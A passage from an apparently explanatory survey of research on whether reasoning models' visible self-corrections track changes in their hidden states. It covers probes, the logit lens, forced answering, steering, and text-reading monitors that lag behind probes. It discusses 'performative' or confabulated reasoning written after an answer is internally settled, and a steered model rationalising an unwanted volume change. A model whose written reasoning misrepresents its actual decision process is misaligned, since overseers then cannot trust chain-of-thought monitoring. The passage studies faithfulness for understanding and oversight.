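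The mathematics result is weaker evidence of correction than it first appears. Of 320,000 pairs of attempts, 50,574 went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. Since the models' first answers were wrong about twice as often as right, they corrected about 23% of their wrong answers and replaced about 23% of their right answers with wrong ones. Finding a right answer is harder than finding a wrong one, so the models were doing more than changing answers at random, but they don't seem to have been good at recognising which answers to keep. The main comparison is also with the first attempt, not with a second attempt under a neutral prompt, so part of the gain may come from just trying again.

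### The case for a learned phrase

The best evidence for the text-pattern reading comes from experiments in which changing the training text changes a model's use of revision phrases. Aneesh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict the products of chemical reactions. Before training, the model used phrases like "wait" or "let me reconsider" in every trace. They fine-tuned it on 40,000 traces from a larger model, Kimi K3, only 11% of which contained such a phrase. Afterwards, 13% of the smaller model's traces contained one, and two further rounds of training on its own outputs raised this only to 15%.

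After fine-tuning, the model stopped reconsidering even though it still got 69% of reactions wrong. Kimi K3, which wrote the training traces, had little to reconsider, partly because the researchers had shown it the correct product. The smaller model seems to have copied Kimi K3's confident style without having the same grounds for confidence. When Aneesh and colleagues asked the fine-tuned model to consider alternatives, it used revision phrases about 2.4 times as often but became no more accurate.

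Kang and colleagues got a similar result in mathematics. They fine-tuned two models on traces cut after the first, second, or up to the sixth candidate answer, keeping the total amount of training text the same. Models trained on traces with six answers wrote 5,636 more tokens after their own first answer than models trained on traces with one. Their accuracy was about 4 points higher, but only 0.3 points of that gain came from what they did after the first answer. The rest came from better first answers.

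In another experiment, Kang and colleagues varied the share of training traces that contained a wrong answer followed by a right one, from none to all. Training on more of these examples did not make the models better at correcting themselves. The chance that a model would replace a wrong answer with a right one stayed between 5% and 6% for Llama and around 4% for Qwen, with no trend in either. Reinforcement learning mainly improved first answers, raising their accuracy by 4.6 points in one model and 7.7 in another, while the contribution of later reflection grew by only 0.3 and 0.1 points.

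A model can learn to write like someone who checks their work without getting better at checking. Without evidence to the contrary, it is therefore reasonable to assume that a given "wait" appears because the training text had one in similar places.

### When a first guess conflicts with the reasoning

People learn the word "wait" from other people too, but when they say it, they have often noticed something. Some people also say it far more than others. Similarly, training could determine how readily a model writes "wait", while something in its hidden states determines where in the trace it appears. Experiments that change the overall frequency of a phrase can't rule this out.

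Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, found that a reasoning model may keep checking an answer because it differs from the model's first guess. They had models answer each question 64 times without reasoning, treated these answers as the first guess, and measured how far they were from the answer the model reached by reasoning. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to count how often a letter occurs in a word. Its first guess was 2. Its reasoning gave the correct answer, 3, but it then went on checking at length.

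For three tasks and three models, Dang and colleagues split the questions in half by the size of this discrepancy. The traces were 21% to 43% longer in the half with the larger discrepancies. In a finer comparison, words such as "wait" also became more frequent as the discrepancy grew. The models took about the same number of tokens to reach their first answer whether the discrepancy was large or small, so the extra length came afterwards. Hard questions could lead to both bad guesses and longer reasoning, but difficulty alone doesn't easily explain why the extra length came after the first answer.

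They then tried to remove the influence of the guess. As soon as one of the models wrote its first answer, they deleted the question from its input and let it continue from its own reasoning. The remaining reasoning became 31% to 53% shorter, with little change in accuracy. But the model might also have stopped sooner because, without the question, it had less to check its answer against. In their other intervention, which avoids this problem, they trained false or true first guesses into the model. False guesses led to more excess reasoning and true ones to less.

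A fixed text pattern would not depend on a guess that appears nowhere in the trace, so at least some repeated checking seems to reflect a conflict inside the model. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that steering a model's hidden states towards high confidence makes it less likely to write a backtracking word. The model is in a position like Claire's at lunch, except that the conflicting figure is its own. If it still leans towards 2 after working out 3, the 3 is better described as a transitional credence or a hypothesis than as a settled belief.

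A conflict between R1's guess and its reasoned answer is usually a poor reason to doubt the reasoned answer. On the letter-counting questions, R1 was right 99% of the time when it reasoned and 56% of the time when it guessed. On the 2024 AIME, its guesses were almost always wrong. A "wait" can therefore reflect a real state of the model even when it follows a correct answer in which the model has found no mistake.

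## Whether the final answer can be read before the trace states it

A visible revision isn't a change of mind if the model had already settled on the new answer. To look for such cases, researchers try to predict the final answer from an unfinished trace. They often succeed, sometimes before the model has written any reasoning. It is harder to show that the model had already settled on the answer at that point.

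### Three ways to read an unfinished trace

Boppana and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B answer four-option multiple-choice questions from two tests. MMLU-Redux, the easier test, covers 57 subjects and mainly tests recall of facts. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which usually take several steps of reasoning. At many points in each trace, the researchers used three methods to predict which option the model would finally choose. A prediction counted as accurate if it matched the model's final answer, even if that answer was wrong.

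One method was an attention probe. An ordinary probe reads the hidden state of a single token, whereas an attention probe combines the hidden states of all the tokens so far and learns which of them to rely on. In its simplest form, it computes

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot h_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot h_j}}, \qquad z = \sum_i w_i h_i$$

where h_i is the hidden state of token i at one layer, q is a list of numbers that the probe learns in training, and w_i is the weight it gives to token i. The probe then predicts the option from z, the weighted average.

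Boppana and colleagues trained one such probe for each layer, on MMLU traces cut at random points, and reported results for the best one. For R1, it predicted the final answer 88% of the time, averaged over all points in the trace, compared with 32% for an ordinary probe. Information about the answer therefore seems to be present at only some tokens. A probe might compute part of the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. The researchers tested for this by training a probe on random answers, and it did no better than chance. But any probe trained on random answers would fail to predict real ones, so this test doesn't rule out much.

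For forced answering, which needs no training, they cut R1's trace, inserted the marker that ends its reasoning, and wrote the start of a reply up to the point where an option's letter belongs. They then took the model's next-token probabilities for A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to 1. For example, if the model gives A 0.30, B 0.45, C 0.03 and D 0.12, the forced answer is B, with a confidence of 0.45/0.90, or 50%.

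The last method used only the text. A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the question and the trace so far and tried to infer which option the first model would choose. It was instructed not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" unless the wording leaned towards one option. Researchers call a model that reads another's reasoning this way a monitor.

### Easy questions, hard questions and model size

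On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were both highly accurate from the start of the trace, for both R1 and GPT-OSS. The monitor could not identify the answer until later. One question was about what people meant by the term "New World Order". Before R1 had written anything, the probe assigned a probability of over 90% to the answer R1 eventually gave. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction did not change.

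On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and forced answering started much lower and improved gradually, as did the monitor. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast each method's accuracy rose over the trace. For R1, the slopes of the probe and the monitor differed by 0.417 on MMLU and by 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond.

The figure 0.417 is a difference between two slopes, not a lead of 41.7 percentage points. Suppose that, over a whole trace, a probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 100% and a monitor's from 40% to 100%. If the trace is one unit long, the slopes are 0.2 and 0.6, and they differ by 0.4. If the probe instead rose from 40% to 80% and the monitor from 20% to 60%, the slopes would be equal, although the probe would be 20 points ahead throughout. A figure near zero therefore means that the hidden states and the text became more informative at about the same rate, though the text may still lag behind.

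The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond. So the finding that the text and the hidden states track each other more closely on hard questions holds well for R1 but only partly for GPT-OSS. The probes used on GPQA were trained on MMLU, and poor transfer could have made the answers look less readable than they were. Forced answering, which involves no such transfer, gave a similar pattern for both models.

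Part of the gap on MMLU arises because the monitor's instructions forbid it to use its own knowledge. At the start of a trace there is almost no text to read, so it has to reply "N/A" even if the answer is obvious from the question. The probe, however, reads hidden states that the model computed over that same question. The gap shows that the model had not yet endorsed an answer in the text, but it doesn't show that the model was concealing one. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative", but a person who is 90% sure of a date may also say "let me think" and sincerely go through the alternatives.

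They repeated the MMLU experiment on four smaller models distilled from R1. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. With the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, it started higher, stayed level for a while and rose late. Averaged over the trace, accuracy was 55% for the smallest model, 73% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 88% for R1, which has 671 billion parameters. A larger model has probably memorized more of the facts that MMLU covers, so it has less to work out. But R1 differs from the smaller models in more than size, since it was trained partly by reinforcement learning and they were trained only by imitation.

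### Reading the next token early

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used a method that needs no trained probe. The logit lens takes the step that normally turns the last layer's hidden state into next-token probabilities and applies it to earlier layers:

$$p^{l} = \text{softmax}\left(W\,\text{norm}(h^{l})\right)$$

Here h is the hidden state after layer l, norm rescales it, W is the matrix the model applies after its last layer, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. The lens shows roughly what the model would write next if it stopped computing at that layer.

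Li and colleagues applied the lens to nine open-weight models on seven tests of reasoning. At the end of each step in a trace, they counted the model as committed if the lens gave the correct answer's token a probability above 0.3. Separately, software checked whether the correct answer had appeared anywhere in the text so far. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement varied widely by test, from 4.4% for one model on a planning test to 91.6% for another on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

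Suppose a five-step trace about the divisors of 360 should reach the answer 24. The lens gives "24" a probability above 0.3 from the third step on, but the text first mentions 24 in the fifth. The two measures agree on the first two steps, where neither shows 24, and on the fifth, where both do, so the agreement is 60%. Now suppose the model settles on 6 in the first step, but the text reads as undecided until it states 6 in the fifth. The lens probability for "24" stays low and the text never contains 24, so the measures agree on all five steps. This trace would get a perfect score even though the model settled on its answer four steps before the text stated it.

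The measure tracks only the correct answer, so it can't detect an early commitment to a wrong one. This seriously limits its use for testing whether models revise their beliefs, because most revisions worth studying start from a wrong answer. If a model writes 6 and later corrects it to 24, a low reading for "24" at the start is compatible with a firm belief in 6, a vague hypothesis, or no view.

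Li and colleagues found that 58.0% of 168,302 mismatches occurred at steps where the lens reading had stabilised. They call these steps "confabulated" and interpret them as written after the model had internally resolved the answer. But their criterion requires only that the two measures disagree and that the probability changes by less than 0.02 from one step to the next, so a reading that stays low can also meet it. If the text has already given 24 and the lens reading for "24" stays at 0.05 for the next five steps, all five can count as confabulated, though the lens shows no commitment to the answer at any of them.

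Some results suggest that this happened often. One of the nine models, Gemma 3 27B, compresses its output probabilities, so all 5,880 of its mismatches fell into this category. Excluding it lowers the overall share only to 56.5%. Stronger evidence is that an estimated 85% of the confabulated steps were in traces where the lens had not detected the answer two or more steps ahead of the text. In such traces, a long gap between committing to an answer and stating it is unlikely, unless the text never gives the correct answer in a form the software recognises. On MMLU-Pro, the answer typically appeared in the text before the lens detected it.

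Li and colleagues examined 1,704 of these steps more closely. The average probability of the correct answer was 0.85, and the favoured answer never changed during them. These steps fit their interpretation well, but they are a small sample of nearly 98,000. The 58.0% figure shows that the lens reading was flat in most mismatches, but it doesn't show how many of those flat readings were high.

The lens can also miss an answer that the model has. It measures how likely the answer is to come next, and a model that has worked out 24 may be about to write "therefore" instead. In one trace, a model derived that the minimum of an expression was 16 while the lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00. The probability rose to 1.00 at the next step, when the model wrote its conclusion. Li and colleagues compared the lens with Patchscopes, a second technique for reading hidden states, and the two agreed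 on about three quarters of steps. In nearly all the others, Patchscopes found the correct answer and the lens did not. So models may have committed to some answers earlier than the lens suggests.

The clearest example of an early reading comes from ProsQA, a planning test that uses made-up words. On one question, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 had a lens reading above 0.8 for the correct answer from the first step, and then wrote more than 30 further steps. It got 98.3% of the whole test right, but models that had to answer ProsQA questions without reasoning got almost none right. If this model had the answer so early, one would expect it to do better than that when asked outright. The direct prompt may have caused another problem, such as wrongly formatted replies, or the correct word may become likely before the model can give it as its answer.

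### Before the first word of reasoning

Three other studies looked at hidden states from before the reasoning starts. They report their results as AUC, which is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "yes" case than to a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a model's decision to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They used two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two sets of requests. Just before the first reasoning token, a simple probe predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.95 in three. The probe's performance dropped about 5% of the way into the trace but was close to perfect by the end. Its predictions before the reasoning and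 at the end agreed in more than 80% of cases.

They also steered the models' hidden states. For the steering direction, they took the average hidden state before reasoning in cases with a tool call and in cases without one, and used the difference between the two. At the highest strength, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the requests and the direction. Steering along an unrelated direction reversed none. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it produced reasoning that justified setting the volume to 100, and did so.

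This shows that the direction affects what the model does. But Esakkiraja and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote its reasoning, so the result doesn't show that the hidden state before reasoning fixed the decision.

*Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* tested five instruction-tuned models on questions with two possible answers. These models can write out their reasoning but have not had the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Before the model began its reasoning, probes predicted its final answer with an AUC of at least 0.98 on spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour. The AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 on sports questions and from 0.69 to 0.88 on logic puzzles, where writing out the reasoning improved accuracy most. Steering along the probe's direction changed many answers, and changed them more often than equally large pushes in other directions.

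The same method gave much weaker results on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. The AUC exceeded 0.9 only for anachronisms and was considerably lower on the other three tasks. Steering had a negligible effect on the model's answers, even for anachronisms.

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) found even weaker evidence that the answer can be read early. Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and decided at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning, a probe on the model's hidden states predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664, compared with 0.631 for a classifier that saw only the conversation's text. The difference is within the margin of error, so the hidden states added little to what could be predicted from the text. After the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.976, but it may have picked up the decision from what the model had just written.

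A probe may miss an early decision that the model has made. To check for this, Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to decide immediately, without reasoning. On that version, the probe reached 0.997 at the end of the prompt, so it can detect an early decision when there is one.

### What could reconcile the results

The tasks differ in how much reasoning they need. A model can often determine without much reasoning whether any of its tools fits a request, or that nobody had an iPhone at Iwo Jima. Deciding when to interrupt a conversation takes more. Without reasoning, the untrained Qwen3-8B chose to speak in 99% of the cases where it should have stayed silent, so there was no sensible decision for a probe to detect. The same pattern appears within individual studies, in the contrast between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond and in the low AUC for logic puzzles. It also appears within a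 single model. GPT-OSS 20B's decisions about tools were easy to predict before it reasoned, but most of its answers in the other study were not.

Some early readings may also reflect the prompt more than any decision. If a user asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume, a person unfamiliar with the model could guess that it won't call a tool. A probe could score well by detecting this mismatch, even if the model had not yet concluded anything from it. Mendi and Bent's comparison with a text-only classifier controls for part of this. If that classifier predicted tool use with an AUC of 0.9, a probe's 0.95 would be much weaker evidence that the model had already decided.

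Training could also matter. According to *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, reasoning models may rely more on what they write because reinforcement learning has rewarded useful reasoning. The results for anachronisms fit this explanation, since GPT-OSS 20B's answer was readable in advance but steering didn't change it. But GPT-OSS 20B is also a mixture of experts, a design in which only some of the parameters are active for each token. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because they thought such a model needed a different technique. The failure to steer it may therefore be due more to the method than to its being a reasoning model.

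All three studies read the hidden state at a single token before the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues found a large difference between reading one token and reading many, so a weak result from a single token can mean that the information was elsewhere. This is less of a concern for *Why2Speak*, because its probe succeeded at the same position on the retrained model. However, retraining may have moved the decision to a place where a simple probe could find it.

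The task probably explains most of the variation. If a model can answer without reasoning, its answer is usually readable before it starts to reason; otherwise the answer becomes readable as the reasoning proceeds.

### Predictable, available and settled

Even a perfect early prediction of the final answer wouldn't prove that the model had already settled on that answer. If Ana always gets this kind of sum right in the end, her teacher can predict, before Ana has read the question, that she will write 24, but Ana still has to work it out.

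The probe's confidence is also separate from the model's. When a probe gives option B 90%, that is the classifier's estimate of the chance that the model will end up choosing B. Similarly, a teacher may be 90% confident that Ana will answer 24 when Ana has no idea yet. The probe's confidence was well calibrated for R1, so its 90% predictions came true about 90% of the time. It is therefore a good forecast of what R1 will say, but it doesn't show how confident R1 was.

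In Sosis's restarts, the models were on course for the right answer well before they could give it when forced to respond. A forecast can therefore predict the final answer before the model can state it.

Forced answering avoids this problem because it shows that the model can produce the answer at that point. But the answer it gives when interrupted may be no more settled than the word Una scribbled down when her time ran out. Interruption can also change the answer. With the distilled models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace, while the accuracy of the probe's predictions held steady or improved. Boppana and colleagues suggest that a model stopped abruptly may rely too heavily on the calculation it is in the middle of. In the divisor trace, a model cut off just after "3 × 2 × 1 =" might answer 6 for this reason alone.

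The anachronism questions come closest to showing that answers were settled in advance. The final answers of the five instruction-tuned models could be predicted almost perfectly beforehand, and the models changed only 2% to 14% of their answers when the researchers replaced the working with an ellipsis. But the models changed 52% to 78% of their answers when the researchers inserted working that pointed to the opposite answer.

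The result shows that a model can be open to contrary reasons even when its answer is readable early. If its reasoning turns up a problem, it may still give the answer up, though on easy questions there is usually no problem to find. The result doesn't show that the answers were never settled. People who have settled a question can still be talked out of their answer, and the models' own working would seldom have contained the planted mistakes.

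The traces with the steadiest probe readings are better evidence that R1 had settled on an answer than any average. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% at the start and never fell below that. In many of these, R1 probably had nothing left to decide. But the readings would look much the same if R1 had started with a strong hypothesis that then passed every check.

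### Eighty-seven traces out of a hundred

We should also expect high accuracy if models rarely revise their answers. Suppose that in 87 of 100 traces the model never changes its answer, and in the other 13 it writes one answer, finds a mistake and replaces it. The figure of 87 is invented but realistic, because Cheng and colleagues found only one proposed answer in 84% to 89% of traces. Suppose also that a readout reports the answer the model currently favours and contains no information about what it will favour later.

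We take the reading just after the first intermediate answer. It matches the final answer in the 87 traces without a revision and misses it in the 13 with one, so the readout is 87% accurate. Even so, in all 13 the model favoured the first answer and then gave it up, rather than staging a revision after it had already settled on the final answer.

More generally, if U traces out of 100 never change their answer and an early readout matches the final answer in M of them, then

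$$\text{matches in traces with a revision} \;\ge\; M - U$$

With M and U both at 87, the minimum number of revised traces that match is zero. If the readout were 95% accurate, at least eight of the 13 revised traces would have to match. Those eight would be worth examining, but they need not be staged. A model might write 24, switch to 6 and return to 24, and the early reading would then match because 24 was the model's first answer. Some matches could also be due to chance, especially when there are only two or four options.

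The reverse mistake is possible too. Of a readout's 87 matches, 80 might come from traces without a revision and seven from traces with one. In some of those seven, the model could have settled on 24 before it wrote 6. So we can't tell from the overall accuracy how many revisions were staged, and this applies to R1's 88% on MMLU as well. That average also includes points late in the trace, where the text may already have given the answer.

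Results on stopping early have the same limitation. When Boppana and colleagues took the probe's answer as soon as its confidence reached 95%, they saved 68% of R1's tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of its accuracy, so most of the skipped text evidently didn't affect the score. But if a model revises only a few percent of its answers, the lost 3% may include many of the cases where further reasoning would have corrected a wrong answer.

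To find staged revisions, researchers have to examine the 13 revised traces separately, using forced answers and probes while the written answer is still 6. If both already favour 24 at that point, and continue to do so until the written answer changes, the model had probably settled on 24 before it wrote "wait".

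## Whether visible revisions coincide with changes in internal confidence

When a model visibly replaces answer A with answer B, researchers need to know which answer it favoured when it wrote A to tell whether its confidence changed. Strong support for A in the hidden states would suggest that the model was committed to A, and strong support for B would suggest that the revision was staged. If the hidden states were divided between the two, the model had probably not decided yet.

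### Reading the model when it writes A

In the divisor trace, A is 6 and B is 24. A researcher could stop the model at a given point, force an answer, and compare the probabilities of 6 and 24. Right after "6 divisors", the model might repeat the 6 only because it is already in the text. It would therefore be better to take several readings, from just before the 6 until after the 24, and compare them with readings from traces whose answer never changes.

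Most traces contain only one answer, so a probe trained to predict the final answer can do well just by detecting the answer in the text so far. When the model has just written 6, we therefore learn little from a probe that reads 6 and much more from one that reads 24, because 24 isn't in the text yet.

Cheng and colleagues, Boppana and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues each did part of this test, but none of them did all of it.

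### Continuing from a wrong answer

Cheng and colleagues came closest to selecting the right traces. They took wrong answer proposals on problems where the model had also proposed the correct answer, in the same trace or in another attempt, and had the model continue four times from each. Depending on the model, 72% to 80% of the continuations ended in the same wrong answer, and 16% or 17% ended in the correct one. They also had the model continue from correct proposals on problems it sometimes got wrong. These proposals were more stable, with 88% to 93% of the continuations ending in the correct answer.

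If the models had usually settled on the correct answer before they wrote the wrong one, most continuations from the wrong answer should have ended with the correct one. But about half the proposals in the test set were the last in their trace, and the model normally stops after its last proposal. This probably raised the share of continuations that kept the wrong answer.

The totals could also hide large differences between proposals. With Olmo 3 32B, 42 of the 260 continuations from 65 wrong proposals ended correctly. Forty of these could come from just ten proposals after which the model recovered in all four continuations, in which case it might already have settled on the correct answer. Or the 42 could come from 42 different proposals, each with one recovery in four continuations, in which case the outcome was still undecided.

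This analysis counts the continuations' final answers but doesn't examine the model's hidden states when it wrote A. A model that keeps its answer in 80% of continuations could have been almost certain of it, or could have had little confidence in it and then failed to find a better answer.

### Fewer reconsiderations in confident traces

Boppana and colleagues read hidden states, but they compared whole traces rather than the moments when an answer changed. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to mark "inflection points" in the text, steps where the model backtracks, reconsiders or has a sudden realisation. They then split 522 R1 traces on MMLU into 215 in which the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at 90% or above and 307 in which it did not, and compared the two groups.

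The confident traces had 2.0 inflection points per 100 steps, and the others had 4.5. Most were reconsiderations in both groups. Explicit backtracking was rare, at 0.1 per 100 steps in the confident traces and 0.3 in the others. GPT-OSS showed a similar contrast, with 5.3 inflection points per 100 steps in confident traces and 9.6 in the rest.

According to the paper's abstract, inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief, but a twofold difference is much weaker than that. R1's overall rate was 0.038 per step, which implies that about 15% of its inflection points were in the constantly confident traces. The same calculation gives about 10% for GPT-OSS. The remaining traces didn't necessarily contain large shifts either, since they would include any trace in which the probe stayed at 60% throughout.

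Boppana and colleagues infer that inflection points are genuine when they appear. The difference is evidence against the view that models write "wait" regardless of their internal state. But hard questions could both lower the probe's confidence and lead to more rechecking, even if no particular "wait" coincided with a loss of confidence. The confident traces also still contained reconsiderations, which look more like routine checks than changes of mind. Gemini was told to mark only genuine changes of course, but its instructions also listed "Wait," and "Hmm" as typical signs, so it may have marked some steps that contained such words but no change of course.

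### Which comes first

Boppana and colleagues defined a shift as a change of 20% in the probe's highest probability from one step to the next. They also checked whether inflection points were more common in the ten steps after a shift, and whether shifts were more common in the ten steps after an inflection point.

For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift in internal confidence as in stretches without a shift, as we would expect if the text reflected a change that had already happened inside the model. R1 did not show this pattern on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, inflection points seemed to come before shifts on both tests, though on MMLU they were also more common after shifts. Using a different window or threshold changed the trends substantially, and the researchers concluded that there was no consistent order.

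The definition of a shift makes it hard to apply these results to revisions. If the probe's probability for A rises from 60% to 85% after a successful check, this counts as a shift, even though the answer is the same and only the confidence has changed. If A falls from 55% to 45% while B rises from 45% to 55%, the most probable answer changes, but this doesn't count as a shift because the highest probability is still 55%. A better test would find the step at which the probe's most probable answer changes from A to B and compare it with the step at which the written answer changes.

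### Two multiple-choice questions

In one of R1's traces, on the question about the term "New World Order", the probe favoured the same answer throughout, so there was no change of mind.

The other question asks what Python 3 outputs for a line that tries to print the first item of a tuple. The line omits the brackets that Python 3 requires after "print", so it causes an error, though it would work in Python 2. At first the probe favoured the answer that would be correct in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. At step 38, R1 considered the difference between the two versions and corrected its answer, and the probe switched at about the same point.

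This trace comes close to passing the A-then-B test. The probe had to forecast R1's final answer, and before the correction it confidently forecast a different one. R1 probably favoured the Python 2 answer until it identified the problem, though it may have already settled internally on its final answer without the probe detecting it. The problem was also a good reason to change the answer, so the revision doesn't look like drift.

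But this is a single trace that Boppana and colleagues chose as an illustration, and they don't report how often revisions look like this. Like Detective Fletcher, R1 could also have been at 90% while the question was still open.

### Whether a model registers that an answer is wrong

A model could also favour A while something in its hidden states indicated that A was wrong. Zhang and colleagues looked for such signs with their correctness probe, which computes the probability that an intermediate answer is correct as

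$$p = \sigma\left(\text{ReLU}(eW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2\right)$$

Here e is the hidden state after the last layer, the W's and b's are numbers that the probe learns, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and σ turns the result into a probability. In many cases a simpler probe without the middle step did as well. The researchers tested five distilled R1 models and QwQ-32B, which was trained by reinforcement learning, on three sets of math problems and a set of logic puzzles called KnowLogic.

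The probes generally separated correct from incorrect answers well. Most had an AUC above 0.7, and the probe for the 32-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model exceeded 0.9 on AIME problems, though that test contained only 104 pieces of reasoning from 25 problems. The probes did this less well on logic problems. The one for the 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model reached 0.67 on KnowLogic, compared with 0.84 on MATH.

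Zhang and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how closely the probe's probabilities match the share of answers that are correct. They sorted answers into groups by predicted probability and computed

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

where n_b is the number of answers in group b, n is the total, acc is the share that is correct, and conf is the average predicted probability. If the probe gives 100 answers a probability of 0.8 and 75 of them are correct, the gap for that group is 0.05. The overall error was 0.10 or less in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and test, and 0.13 or 0.14 in the other three.

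The researchers also tested the Llama model's probes on kinds of problems they weren't trained on. The probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH, the two easier mathematics sets. On logic puzzles, the probe trained on MATH had an AUC of 0.63 and the one trained on GSM8K only 0.56. Part of the reason is that correctness is hard to detect on these puzzles at all, since even a probe trained on them had an AUC of only 0.67. The probe trained on logic puzzles had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.81 on mathematics, but its probabilities were badly calibrated there. So the signal doesn't clearly meet the uniformity criterion for a belief.

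The signal also appears before the model has written the answer. On MATH, a probe that read the hidden state a tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning predicted whether the coming answer would be correct with about 65% accuracy, and accuracy peaked at 79% near the end. These accuracies are weak evidence, because about 77% of that model's intermediate answers on MATH were correct, so a probe that always predicted "correct" would have scored about the same. The AUC is stronger evidence because that strategy doesn't raise it.

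If a probe of this kind gave the 6 in the divisor trace a low score, the model's internal state might have contained a sign of error when it wrote 6. A later "wait" would then be a response to that sign, and the 6 would probably not have been a settled belief. But the researchers trained the probe to detect wrong answers, including those in which the model had high confidence, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model's confidence was low. A high score for a wrong answer may be more revealing, because the model may have been in much the same state as when it answers correctly.

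### What correctness probes miss

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) examined what such probes miss. They gave hard mathematics problems to two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and collected traces that ended in a wrong answer. At intervals along each trace, they had the model continue several times from that point and counted how often it reached the correct answer. In some traces, the model could still reach the correct answer until the end. In others, it could do so until a particular step, after which it almost never did. On the remaining problems, it almost never succeeded even from the start.

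They then trained a probe to predict whether a trace would end correctly. For the larger model, the probe gave a probability of at least 50% to the wrong answer in 47% of the traces that stayed recoverable and in 81% of those that became unrecoverable partway through. It therefore did worst where the model was least likely to correct itself. One explanation is that the probe was detecting the model's commitment to its mistake.

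However, the order reversed when Subhnil and colleagues trained a new probe on the same hidden states, partly using how often the continuations succeeded. The original probe scored an unrecoverable trace above a recoverable one 76% of the time, while the new probe did so only 40% of the time. The two probes differ in several other ways, so we can't attribute the reversal to the training labels alone. Still, it means that neither score is simply the model's own confidence, and a low score for confidence in A may depend on how researchers trained the probe.

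The hidden states also added little to what the text alone could predict. The original probe had an AUC of 0.81 with both models, while a classifier that saw only features of the text, such as how often it contained verification or backtracking, reached 0.78 with the smaller model and 0.77 with the larger. The researchers had decided in advance to count a gain of at least 0.05 as evidence that a probe used information from the hidden states, but the gains were only 0.03 and 0.04. For about half the traces, the hidden state they used for the final step came from an earlier step, which may have weakened their results.

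A probe can seem better than it is if it only recognises hard questions, since the model gets many of those wrong. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested for this with a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for every token. After 48 tokens of reasoning, in traces that had not yet stated an answer, a probe of the model's hidden states predicted whether the answer to a logic question would be correct with an AUC of 0.758. The model's average token confidence gave an AUC of only 0.515. On a second set of questions, though, token confidence combined with simple features of the question did about as well as the hidden states.

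Kirin removed the effect of difficulty by comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so it wasn't only detecting hard questions. However, a language model fine-tuned to make the same prediction from the text did about as well. The within-question result comes from one small model and one kind of puzzle, and the same comparison was inconclusive on school mathematics.

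Zhang and colleagues' AUCs are calculated across answers to many different problems, so difficulty may also account for part of them. For revisions, the most useful comparison would be within a single trace, between the score of an answer of 6 and the score of the 24 that replaces it.

### A direction for confidence

These probes only read hidden states, but Cheng and colleagues also changed them to test whether confidence affects what a model does after it proposes an answer. After each proposed answer, they added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and averaged the digits the model might write next, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gave 7 and 8 a probability of 0.5 each, its reported confidence was 7.5.

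They divided the proposals at the median into a high-confidence group, M⁺, and a low-confidence group, M⁻, took about a hundred from each, and computed

$$v_{\text{conf}} = \frac{1}{|M^+|}\sum_{p \in M^+} h(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|M^-|}\sum_{q \in M^-} h(q)$$

where h is the hidden state at the end of the added words. The result is a direction in the model's hidden states. The directions they got from five different sets of questions were very similar, and rewording the confidence question made little difference.

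Adding this direction to the hidden state at the end of a proposal, without the confidence question, changed how likely the model was to continue with a word such as "wait" or "but". Steering towards low confidence raised this probability by 36 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model, and steering towards high confidence lowered it by 22 to 34 points. When the researchers kept steering after mid-trace proposals, steering towards high confidence removed an average of about four later proposals and 1,300 tokens, while steering towards low confidence added nearly five proposals and 2,500 tokens.

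The direction might have encoded only a proposal's position in the trace, because late proposals tend to be more confident than early ones. To test this, Cheng and colleagues chose high- and low-confidence proposals from similar positions in their traces. The resulting direction kept 89% of the effect on backtracking words, so position explains little of it.

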